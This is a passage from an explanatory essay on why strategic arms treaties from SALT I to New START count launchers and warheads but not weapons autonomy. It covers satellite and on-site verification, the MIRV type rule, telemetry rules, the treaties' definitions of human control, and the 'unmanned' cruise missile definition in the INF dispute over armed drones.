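# Why strategic arms treaties count launchers and warheads but not autonomy

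## What strategic arms treaties count, and what autonomy means for a nuclear weapon

Strategic arms treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could fire at each other's homeland. The two governments signed the first of them in the early 1970s. The latest, New START, dates from 2010 and expired in February 2026. The treaties capped the number of missiles, bombers and warheads each side could keep, and gave each side agreed ways to check the other's count.

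No strategic arms treaty limits how much a weapon does without a human decision. Suppose two missiles sit in identical silos. Officers in a nearby bunker will fire the first if the president orders them to, while a computer that reads the warning sensors would itself order the launch of the second, which is hypothetical. New START would count each as one deployed missile and one deployed launcher, plus the warheads it carries. A silo enters the count when its builders first install and close the door, regardless of the wiring inside.

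### The objects, and how the treaties sort them

A warhead is the part that explodes. On a long-range missile, it sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it descends through the atmosphere. New START counts the shells on a missile. A strategic delivery vehicle is a missile or heavy bomber that carries nuclear weapons to a distant target. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a crew fires the missile.

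The definitions are physical, based on how a weapon flies or what it is built to carry. The U.S. Department of State's *Definitions Annex* to START I, the 1991 treaty, defines a ballistic missile as a weapon-delivery vehicle with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path", meaning that it coasts like a thrown stone for most of its flight. It defines a bomber as an airplane of a type built or converted to carry bombs or air-to-surface missiles.

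Within these classes, the treaties sort weapons by range, basing and payload. Dodge (2025) puts the line between intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and shorter-range missiles at 5,500 kilometres. For basing, New START assigns ICBM launchers to ICBM bases, submarine launchers to ballistic missile submarines, and heavy bombers to air bases. START I grouped heavy bombers by payload, depending on whether they carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, other nuclear arms or only conventional arms.

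Test flights reveal a missile's range, and satellites can photograph its base. Payload is harder to verify because satellites can't show how many re-entry vehicles are under a nose cone, so New START gave inspectors the right to visit bases and confirm the declared number. Where counting was awkward, the parties agreed to use a fixed number instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), each side's limit of 1,550 warheads applied to the actual number on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed bomber, however many bombs it could carry.

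### Why count at all

Much of the reasoning behind counting launchers and warheads comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The book grew out of a summer study by scholars at Harvard and MIT, and Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) notes that it circulated widely among members of the new Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Its premise was that enemies can have a common interest in how each side arms, since technology might drag both into a war that neither wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) still defines arms control in similar terms, as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, and lower the political and economic costs of being ready for it.

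The first of those aims had the most influence. Suppose each side's missiles could destroy most of the other's on the ground. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace has to ask whether the other side is about to fire. If it may lose most of its force by waiting, firing first starts to look sensible. The other government can follow the same reasoning, and knows that its opponent can too. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, quotes Schelling and Halperin calling this reward for the side that starts a war the "most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons". The solution was forces that could survive an attack and retaliate later. *Reciprocal measures for arms stablization* (Schelling, 1960) argues for making retaliatory forces more secure, less prone to accident and under less pressure to strike quickly. It also reaches the odd conclusion that a weapon able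 to hit cities but not missiles might be more stabilizing than one that can hit missiles.

Counting serves the other purposes more directly. A declared and inspected total lets each side plan against a known force, which is the predictability that New START's preamble mentions. Equal ceilings give parity, so neither government has to explain at home why it accepted less than its rival. Knowing the total also means that neither side has to buy weapons to match a worst-case estimate of the other's force.

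There are serious doubts about the theory. Jervis points out that it treats the two states as interchangeable, although some wars start because nobody deterred an aggressive state. Gavin points out that Schelling himself, in a memo that reached Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, recommended planning for nuclear strikes as a form of bargaining, which was unlikely to promote stability. Still, the theory shaped the treaties, and by its logic an automatic launch system can both strengthen and weaken stability. If retaliation is certain, a surprise attack gains the attacker little, but if the sensors are wrong, the system can start a war that nobody ordered. Schelling's list of desirable qualities could include both effects, which a count of silos doesn't measure.

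### Four jobs that a machine can take over

Here, autonomy means that a machine performs a specific function without a human decision at that moment. The function must be specified because a nuclear weapon involves several, and a machine can perform one while people control the rest.

Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020) describes how an American launch order goes from the president to a military centre, normally the Pentagon's "war room", which formats it with authentication and unlock codes and transmits it straight to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The crews cannot act without it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Importance of the Nuclear Triad* (2020), an ICBM stays locked until its operators receive a code contained in a valid order. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) separates the human task of checking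 what the warning and communication systems report from that of deciding whether to fire. A machine could take over the checking while people formally kept the decision.

In flight, a crew steers a bomber, but missiles steer themselves. A ballistic missile's guidance system steers it while its engines burn. A cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft, steers itself all the way. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) describes microprocessors that keep cruise missiles on course by inertial guidance or terrain-following radar during flights that last hours.

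Choosing a target is separate from navigating to it. Planners choose a ballistic missile's targets before launch, and its guidance system, however sophisticated, only steers it to them. A weapon that searched an area and selected among the objects it found would also be choosing its target.

Detonation is the last step, and machines have long controlled it. Frankel notes that the warheads of modern ICBMs arm only in flight, so no signal could set one off in its silo. A fuze then detonates the warhead when it reaches its target. With the Minuteman III, the current American ICBM, people decide whether to launch and choose the target, and machines control the flight and the detonation.

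"Uncrewed" ("unmanned" in the treaties) means that nobody is aboard, which is separate from whether a weapon is autonomous. Every ICBM is uncrewed, though few people would describe it that way. A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is also uncrewed, but a pilot on the ground flies it and a person decides when it fires. By contrast, the Phalanx gun is carried on many warships with crews of hundreds, yet in its automatic mode it detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles with no human decision about each one.

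### After launch

An American ICBM receives no commands after launch. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) describes the stages of a flight from the continental United States to Russia. The engines burn for about five minutes and lift the missile above the atmosphere. It then coasts along an arc for twenty or twenty-five minutes, on a path determined only by Newtonian mechanics. Re-entry and descent take about a minute, during most of which hot plasma around the re-entry vehicle would block a radio signal. The missile's time without human control, from the last possible human intervention to the detonation, is therefore the whole flight, which lasts about thirty minutes, or about half that from a submarine.

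Physics explains only part of this. Nobody can steer a missile home once its engines have stopped, but somebody could still destroy it or disarm its warhead. On test flights, a range safety officer can blow up a missile that strays. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs during the Cold War, refused to put the same device on operational missiles. Allen and Levin cite one of its early commanders, General Thomas Power, who feared that enemy agents could use any such mechanism to turn the missiles into duds. If the worry was that the weapons would fail when ordered to work, it was safer to isolate them from outside commands. This evidence about motives is American, but Allen and Levin state as a general rule that no land-based, sea-based or cruise missile can be recalled or deactivated in flight.

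The two superpowers' Accidents Agreement of 1971 is hard to reconcile with this design. It requires a party whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident to immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel found no American system that could do this to a missile in flight, and no official study of one in Air Force or contractors' archives. He proposed a system in which each missile would hold a secret 32-bit number and destroy itself on receiving the matching number by satellite. An enemy allowed a hundred guesses at one missile's number would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing it.

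Espionage is a stronger objection than guessing, because a spy who stole the list of codes could disarm many missiles at once. Frankel conceded that nothing can bring the probability of espionage down to zero. Allen and Levin argue that modern encryption strengthens the case for an abort link and that Sentinel, the planned successor to Minuteman, should have one. They may well be right about the radio engineering, but they do less to show that a government would accept even a small chance of losing its deterrent to a stolen key.

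Frankel also saw that a silent command to disarm would not be enough, because the target country would still see a warhead on its radar and have to take the sender's word that it was harmless. So one of his options was to detonate the warhead at very low yield near the top of its arc, where the other side's satellites could detect the x-rays. Any promise about what a weapon's electronics will do has the same problem, since the other side cannot see inside.

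Bombers are the exception because they can be recalled until the crew releases its weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense lists this among their advantages. New START's lenient rule of counting one warhead per bomber therefore happens to favour the only delivery vehicle that a government can call back. But no treaty needed a category for weapons that act alone after launch, because every ballistic missile does so and the category would not distinguish one missile from another. The American ICBM force has been on continuous alert since 1959, according to the U.S. Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, so full autonomy after launch predates the first strategic arms treaty by more than a decade.

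### What would be new

If so, a nuclear weapon that finds its own way to a target is not new, and a treaty that banned "autonomous nuclear weapons" without defining the term would seem to ban the existing missile forces. A machine doing one of the jobs that people still hold could be new, as could a much longer wait between the last human act and the explosion.

The launch decision matters most for missiles, because everything after it is already automated. American safeguards reflect this. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized anything. If no person makes the launch decision, no one can step in later. With an uncrewed bomber, whether someone could step in after launch would depend on the design. A radio link might preserve recall, but there would be no crew aboard to notice that something was wrong.

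Letting the weapon choose its target after launch would also be a real change, because planners now make that decision in advance. A longer journey would be another. Little can happen during a missile's thirty-minute flight to make a government want it back, except the discovery that the launch was a mistake. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, might travel for several days, and a war could end in that time.

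The usual terms for human control do not capture this. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) gives the Pentagon's 2012 definitions, under which a human is "in the loop" if the weapon requires an operator to select specific targets and authorize the attack on them. A human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in to stop the weapon. By these definitions, a Minuteman missile has a human in the loop before launch but no human on the loop during flight. The joint American and Chinese statement of November 2024 affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A torpedo that a president sent on a week-long voyage without contact would meet that standard as fully as a missile that lands in half an hour.

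## From SALT I to New START: how launchers and warheads became the units

The offensive half of SALT I (the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) was the Interim Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It froze launchers for five years. According to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBM launchers in operation and none under construction. The Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including some that it was still building and could finish. Neither side could start building another fixed launcher after 1 July 1972.

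The agreement forbids new construction but contains neither of those figures, and each government relied on its own count of what the other already had. A protocol set numbers for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The United States could go from 656 launch tubes on 41 submarines to 710 on 44, and the Soviet Union from 740 tubes to 950 on no more than 62 modern submarines. For each extra tube, a country had to dismantle an older launcher.

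### Why launchers

A silo takes a long time to dig and stays in place, so satellites can photograph it repeatedly. A missile can be stored in a warehouse, and a warhead is even smaller, so both are harder to monitor. Mark Lowenthal, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in *The START Proposal* (1982) that SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads in part because of what each side could and could not monitor.

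From 1946 to 1970, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in every discussion of arms limits, according to a history released by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency. The Soviet Union usually refused any inspection before general disarmament. But both sides could accept verification by "national technical means", which are a state's own satellites, radars and signals collection. By 1972, American satellites were good enough to make this a serious offer. The Space Review quotes Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, telling an audience that year that photographic satellites were the primary means of verifying SALT.

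Article V of the Interim Agreement protected these methods. Each party would check the other's compliance with its own technical means, would not interfere with the other's means, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The article did not require either side to change its existing construction and overhaul practices, so shipyards that were already covered could stay covered.

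William Harris of the RAND Corporation examined this protection in the 1970s in a secret draft for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *Breakout*, he read it as banning concealment only where it interfered with checking the agreement's own terms. On that reading, a government could have hidden its launch-control electronics from every satellite without violating the agreement, because no term covered them.

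Harris also wrote that this tempted negotiators to limit what they could verify, even when something else mattered more to stability. His examples of important factors that escaped control included the accuracy and manoeuvrability of warheads and breakthroughs in missile defence.

Counting silos also required a rule about their size, since a bigger silo could hold a bigger missile. The Americans worried most about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet missile, and the agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The two delegations could not agree on a definition of "heavy," but they did agree not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. Under that limit, a silo could still gain about 32 percent in volume if it were made 15 percent wider, and about 52 percent if it were also made 15 percent deeper. SALT II later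 capped the increase in volume at 32 percent.

The agreement did not cover mobile missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because their numbers would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union answered that neither side had any, so there was nothing to freeze. Six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposal and said the United States would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

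### What the freeze left out, and who wanted it that way

The freeze at 1,054 launchers against 1,618 was a better bargain for the United States than those numbers suggest, because the United States had more warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that the agreement ignored bombers and did not address warhead numbers, which left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile. They could do this with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, the "bus", which turns and releases them one at a time toward separate targets. *SALT 1*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that the United States had not added a strategic missile since 1967 but led in warheads because it was fitting MIRVs to the missiles it had. It also led in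 bombers.

At least some of the people who left warheads out of SALT I were protecting an American lead in MIRVs, so the difficulty of observing warheads cannot fully explain the omission. Kienenger's *Diverting the Arms Race* describes how the State Department's supporters of a MIRV ban lost to the White House and the Pentagon, which expected MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own.

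Washington's case for freezing launchers was that the Soviet Union was building them faster. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, estimated that Soviet yards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and that the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85, with more than 1,000 missiles, within five years. The United States had no comparable programme that could deliver before 1978. Each side accepted a limit on what worried the other at the time, but refused one on MIRVs.

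### SALT II and the type rule

Soviet MIRVs appeared during the next round of talks. After that, a launcher count could be a very poor guide to the number of warheads, because one silo might hold a missile with a single warhead while an identical silo held one with six.

SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, kept launchers as the basic unit and added ceilings inside ceilings. The text is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Each side could have 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles in all, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Of these, no more than 1,320 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, no more than 1,200 could be for MIRVed ballistic missiles, and no more than 820 could be launchers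 of MIRVed ICBMs. The two governments also declared what they had on the day they signed:

| 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of these, for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of these, for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Launchers and bombers together | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers to reach 2,250, and the United States 33. According to a history of the treaty posted by FAS, the Soviet declaration was used to make sure that both sides were applying the same definitions, and Washington neither needed nor relied on it for verification.

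To enforce the inner ceilings, each side had to know which of the other's silos held MIRVed missiles, and satellites could not see inside closed silos. But new missiles had to be flight-tested. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests to count as reliable, and Lowenthal explained that radar and other sensors could detect a bus releasing its re-entry vehicles even when the test stayed over Soviet territory.

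The negotiators based the type rule on these tests. Once a missile had flown with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, every missile of its type counted as MIRVed, even if the same type had also flown with only one. Likewise, if a silo launcher contained or launched a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted against the MIRV ceilings, except those for testing and training. A party could not exempt a silo by saying that it held the single-warhead version. Both sides could therefore calculate an upper bound on the number of launchers holding MIRVed missiles without knowing what was in each silo.

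SALT II also recorded the highest number of re-entry vehicles that each missile type had carried in a test, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18 and fourteen for the American Poseidon, and forbade either country to exceed it. Either could have evaded this limit by rehearsing an extra release with no re-entry vehicle attached. So the treaty also limited the number of "procedures for releasing or for dispensing", which meant the manoeuvres for aiming at a point and releasing a re-entry vehicle, even if none was released.

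SALT II came closest to regulating what a machine does by itself in its definition of "independently targetable", which mentions "electronic or other computers" that, together with small engines, steer the re-entry vehicles to separate aim points after they leave the booster. No person takes part in that process. But the negotiators cared about how many targets one missile could hit, which a radar operator could work out by watching, and had no interest in how much the computer decided. A second clause extends the definition to any other device that might achieve the same result, so a bus without a computer would also have counted.

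### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule had its hardest test at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Ukraine. In October 1972 they held 120 launchers for the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, according to an American intelligence estimate posted by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified files. American analysts thought the missiles might be meant for European targets, though they could reach the United States.

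The Soviet Union then installed silos of the kind that the Americans associated with the SS-19, which had been flight-tested with six MIRVs. In a *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told Henry Kissinger that two missile fields had 180 launchers, all of the SS-19 type. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-11s and some held SS-19s, with "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators had just said that more of the 180 contained missiles without MIRVs than with them.

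If that was true, at least 91 of the silos held missiles that the MIRV ceilings were not meant to cover. The Americans had no way to check, and checking once would not have been enough, because a crew can replace the missile in a silo with a different one.

A "common understanding" in SALT II counted all 180 ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas toward the MIRV totals, whatever missiles they held. They used up more than a fifth of the 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs that the Soviet Union could have. This seems fair, since the Soviet Union had put two kinds of missile in launchers that looked alike from the outside. The treaty also required any new or substantially rebuilt launcher for MIRVed missiles to look different on the outside from a launcher for other missiles.

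In principle, if one silo were wired to fire without human orders and looked like the rest, a treaty could use the same approach and count them all as automated. But the rule worked on MIRVs because a flight test had shown everyone that the SS-19 carried them. A computer that launches missiles on receiving a signal needs no flight test, because its builders can test it indoors.

### Differences that show what a machine can do

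Aircraft raised a similar problem, because one airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane. SALT II exempted an airplane of a bomber type from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences". These were features that indicated the airplane could not perform a heavy bomber's mission and that other states could verify by national technical means.

"Observable" and "functionally related" are separate requirements. A red stripe on the tail is observable but doesn't affect whether the plane can drop bombs. Removing the bomb racks does affect this, but satellites can't see the change. Visibly building over the bomb bay would meet both requirements. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers in use as tankers and agreed to give them differences that met both requirements within six months of the treaty's entry into force. For the bomber types then in service,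 an external difference alone was enough to distinguish those that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not.

When the parties could find no reliable way to distinguish a weapon covered by the treaty from one outside it, they sometimes banned the covered weapon. The SS-16 was a light Soviet ICBM that apparently shared components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty. Telling deployments of the two apart would have been very difficult, so the United States sought and obtained a ban on producing, testing or deploying the SS-16. FAS lists this ban among the provisions that the parties included specifically for verification. The treaty allowed other missiles to have the SS-16's range and payload.

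SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although both governments said they would keep to the terms. Critics had also found a flaw in counting launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported an exercise in which Soviet crews practised reloading SS-18 silos, and argued that a treaty that didn't count missiles almost invited breakout, a rapid move past the limits. SALT II did forbid rapid-reload systems and the storage of spare missiles at launch sites, but nobody could count the missiles leaving a factory without observers there.

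### START I and New START: inspectors count the warheads

In May 1982 Ronald Reagan proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 missiles. Lowenthal calculated what this would mean if flight tests were still the only evidence of how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three. Its 550 Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650 warheads, but a rule that assigned every missile its tested maximum would have counted 3,850. Another 320 Poseidon missiles, at fourteen each, would have counted as 4,480. These two types alone would have come to 8,330 warheads, well over the limit of 5,000.

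The United States would then have had to scrap missiles to get rid of warheads that did not exist. It would also have had a reason to load each remaining missile to the maximum, since doing so would not change the count. Lowenthal added that a first strike could look more promising with fewer launchers to hit, a concern that goes back to Schelling and Halperin's fear of forces that tempt an attacker. The alternative was to open up missiles and check how many warheads they carried, which he thought the Soviet Union would probably reject and the United States might too.

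Five years later, Moscow accepted inspectors at its missile sites under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of shorter-range missiles. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, extended inspections to strategic forces. Article II lists warheads with missiles, launchers and bombers among the things each party "shall reduce and limit" (text posted by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor).

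The definitions changed to match, since SALT II had required a difference to be visible to national technical means. In START I, according to the State Department's annex of definitions, "distinguishable" means different in ways that national technical means can observe or, if those observations are inconclusive, "visible during inspection". START I also let monitors set up a permanent post around certain missile plants and inspect the containers, launch canisters and vehicles that left.

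START I still counted partly by attribution. It assigned each missile type a number of warheads and treated certain launchers as containing a missile whether or not they did. New START dropped much of this. The State Department's fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains that a launcher normally counted as deployed only if it contained a missile, and that the limit of 1,550 warheads applied to the number each deployed missile actually carried. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers.

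Declared counts need checking, so New START allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. Ten could take place at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, a string of letters and numbers that its owner reported to the other side. Inspectors could compare the identifier on a missile in a depot with the record of where that missile was supposed to be, which made it much harder to show the same missile twice or to keep an unrecorded one.

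At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile. The host crew could cover each re-entry vehicle to hide its exact shape before exposing the missile's front section, the part at the top that holds the re-entry vehicles and sometimes decoys. The inspectors saw a platform with shrouded objects on it and counted the objects, but never looked inside them. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to check.

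New START counted warheads more exactly than any other strategic arms treaty, although its inspectors never saw a warhead. Their eighteen visits a year could check only a small sample of the force. The system worked because the host country did not know in advance which missile inspectors would choose, so it had to report truthfully on all of them.

### Rules about data

A few provisions covered information rather than objects. During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, or readings about its performance, to the ground. The other side can intercept it, and in the 1970s American analysts used it to estimate throw-weight, the weight a missile can send toward its targets, including re-entry vehicles, the bus and decoys. Throw-weight was difficult to estimate any other way, because that required following a missile from launch to re-entry.

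The Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry. As a compromise, SALT II allowed either side to encrypt except when doing so impeded verification. This rule was difficult to apply because only the side doing the encrypting knew what the hidden channels contained. According to Lowenthal, a party that felt obstructed could take the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that could negotiate over complaints but not rule on them.

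START I replaced the compromise with a ban on withholding the data, with some exceptions. The ban covered the three methods defined in the State Department's annex: encryption, which makes the signal look random to anyone without the key; encapsulation, in which the missile records the readings on board and the crew recovers them later; and jamming, which drowns the broadcast in interference. The parties had to broadcast their test data openly and, after each flight, hand over the recordings and the information the other side needed to interpret them. New START did not limit throw-weight, so its verification did not depend on telemetry. It kept a smaller exchange of telemetry for the sake of openness, covering an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year.

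These rules show that two nuclear rivals could agree to share electronic data from their most important weapons. The data describe how a missile performed on one flight. They might show that a bus made ten release manoeuvres, but not what the same software would do with a different target list. A computer in a command bunker does not broadcast telemetry.

### What no inspector saw

None of these treaties allowed inspectors to read guidance software or targeting data, or to see the procedures a crew follows to receive and carry out a launch order. The definitions of a "new type" of missile do not include these things either. START I defines a new type by changes in the number of stages, the propellant, the launch weight, the length, the diameter or the throw-weight, with percentage thresholds for the measurements. Replacing all of a missile's software would therefore not make it a new type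 under the treaty.

The simplest explanation for why the treaties don't count autonomy is that neither side could observe it in the other's forces. The history of the units fits this explanation well. Negotiators counted launchers when they had satellites, classified missiles by warhead capacity when they could follow flight tests, and counted actual warheads once they had inspectors. None of these methods could reveal software or launch procedures, and no government would show its rival how it orders a nuclear attack.

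When negotiators cared enough about something they couldn't see, they usually found a way to deal with it. They counted 180 silos as MIRV launchers without knowing what was in them, banned the SS-16 because it resembled another missile, and eventually let foreign officers inspect their missiles up close. If either side had worried about automation in the other's launch decision, it would probably have made at least one proposal on the subject. The long disputes in SALT II were over cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. The FAS history lists the American objectives as equal numbers, reductions, and restraints on developments that could threaten stability.

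That suggests instead that neither government thought the two sides differed in this respect. Arms control bargaining depends on differences between the two sides. The Soviet Union had bigger missiles, and the United States had more warheads and bombers, so each had something to ask for. But ballistic missiles on both sides flew to their targets without human help, and each government presumably assumed that the other would want people to decide on launch, so a limit on automation would have taken nothing from the rival.

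The United States and the Soviet Union had considered the risk of losing control of their weapons. In the Accidents Agreement of 1971, each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use "as it deems necessary". That wording left the safeguards to each government's judgement, with nothing to count or inspect. Both governments treated launch control as a shared problem that each would handle itself, rather than as a military strength to bargain over.

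In the 1970s, arms treaties probably left out autonomy more because neither side perceived a difference between their systems than because neither could have verified one. The evidence for this is thin, because negotiators would not have documented a concern they didn't have. The two causes also reinforced each other. If one side had automated part of its launch decision, the other would have had trouble finding out, and so would have had no reason to raise the subject in Geneva. If someone had raised it anyway, the two sides would still have faced the problem of verification.

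### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for the five years its text allowed. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but it stopped supplying data about its forces, and the United States withheld much of its own data in response. Each side could still count silos by satellite, as it had in 1972, but again had to rely on intelligence estimates and the other's word for the number of warheads on each missile.

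In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. No formal agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Donald Trump rejected an extension that day and called for experts to work on a new, modernized treaty. He has also wanted China to take part, but Beijing has refused, saying its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones.

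## "Unmanned" as a treaty term: cruise missiles and the INF dispute over armed drones

One category in these treaties, the cruise missile, does depend on the absence of a person, because every treaty that defines it requires it to be "unmanned". From the early 2000s until 2019, Russia relied on that definition to argue that American armed drones, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, were illegal missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Those ranges are too short for a strategic weapon, but the same two governments wrote the treaty between SALT II and START I, and the three treaties share much of their language.

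### One definition in four versions

SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's text, defines cruise missiles as "unmanned, self-propelled, guided, weapon-delivery vehicles" that rely on aerodynamic lift for most of their flight. The INF Treaty (1987), in the Reagan Library's text, dropped "guided" and moved weapon delivery into a separate definition of ground-launched cruise missiles. START I, in the annex that FAS posts, returned weapon delivery to the general cruise missile definition and added "a missile that is" at the beginning. New START kept START I's wording.

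| Element of the definition | SALT II (1979) | INF (1987) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a missile that is" | no | no | yes | yes |
| unmanned | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| self-propelled | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| guided | yes | no | no | no |
| aerodynamic lift over most of the flight | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| weapon delivery | yes | in a second definition | yes | yes |

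Each element of the definition excludes something. A glide bomb has wings but no engine, so it is not self-propelled. A ballistic missile does not depend on lift. A reconnaissance drone delivers no weapon.

The word "unmanned" excludes ordinary warplanes from the INF Treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The F-111 bombers that the United States had in England in 1987, for example, had engines and wings, took off from the ground, dropped bombs and could fly much farther than 500 kilometres. Without "unmanned", the definition would have covered them, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union meant to scrap its bombers. The treaties' definition of a ballistic missile doesn't include the word, presumably because nobody has built a ballistic missile with a crew.

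"Unmanned" covers both a missile that follows a stored map and one that an operator steers by television. "Guided" came closer to describing what the machine does, but it leaves open who or what does the guiding, and the later treaties did not use it.

START I also defined aircraft, in a way that is slightly inconsistent with the official American commentary on the treaty. That commentary, reproduced in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, says that the definition of a cruise missile distinguishes it from "remotely piloted airplanes". But START I defines an airplane as a kind of aircraft, and an aircraft as a "manned machine". If "manned" means having someone aboard, a remotely piloted airplane is a contradiction in terms. If the commentary was right, a large drone with nuclear bombs would then have been neither a cruise missile nor a bomber, since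 a bomber had to be an airplane.

The drafters did look for such gaps. START I prohibited nuclear arms on aircraft other than airplanes if the aircraft had a range of 8,000 kilometres or more. But the treaty defined an aircraft as manned, so the rule did not cover an uncrewed machine with the same range. New START uses the same definition, which matters for bombers that could fly with or without a crew.

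### Drones without weapons in SALT II

The SALT II negotiators wrote rules for pilotless aircraft that carried no weapons. The rules are in the agreed statements and common understandings attached to a short-term protocol, which the European history archive CVCE reproduces in *Protocol to the Treaty between the United States of America* (1979). Until the end of 1981, the protocol would have barred both sides from deploying cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on land- or sea-based launchers.

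A reconnaissance drone can look much like a cruise missile, since both are small aircraft with an engine and no cockpit. So the protocol exempted "unarmed, pilotless, guided vehicles" only if visible external features distinguished them from cruise missiles. Neither side could convert such a vehicle into a cruise missile with a range above 600 kilometres, or a missile of that range into an unarmed vehicle. Both governments also stated that they had no plans to test or deploy unarmed vehicles with that range from land or sea, and each promised to notify the other well in advance if its plans changed. This last understanding did not apply to target drones, which military crews shoot at for practice.

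The ban on turning missiles into drones applies even when the conversion would disarm the missile, probably because a converted cruise missile would still look like one and satellite images could not show whether the warhead was gone.

SALT II applied the same type rule to weapon delivery that it applied to MIRVs. A pilotless aircraft that took off from a land-based launcher therefore fell into one of two categories. It was a cruise missile if its type had delivered weapons, and an unarmed vehicle if its type had never done so and it looked different enough from a missile. The protocol had no category for an armed aircraft that returned and landed.

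The way the drafters measured a cruise missile's range suggests they were picturing a one-way trip. They counted the distance it would fly until it ran out of fuel, from the point of launch to "the point of impact". A Reaper is designed to return and land, so it reaches a point of impact only if it crashes.

### Moscow's complaint

Russia first complained about armed drones in the Special Verification Commission, the INF Treaty's joint body for compliance questions. It did so more than fifteen years before December 2017, according to a State Department fact sheet reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), so the first complaint came in 2002 at the latest, about a year after armed Predator drones first went into combat.

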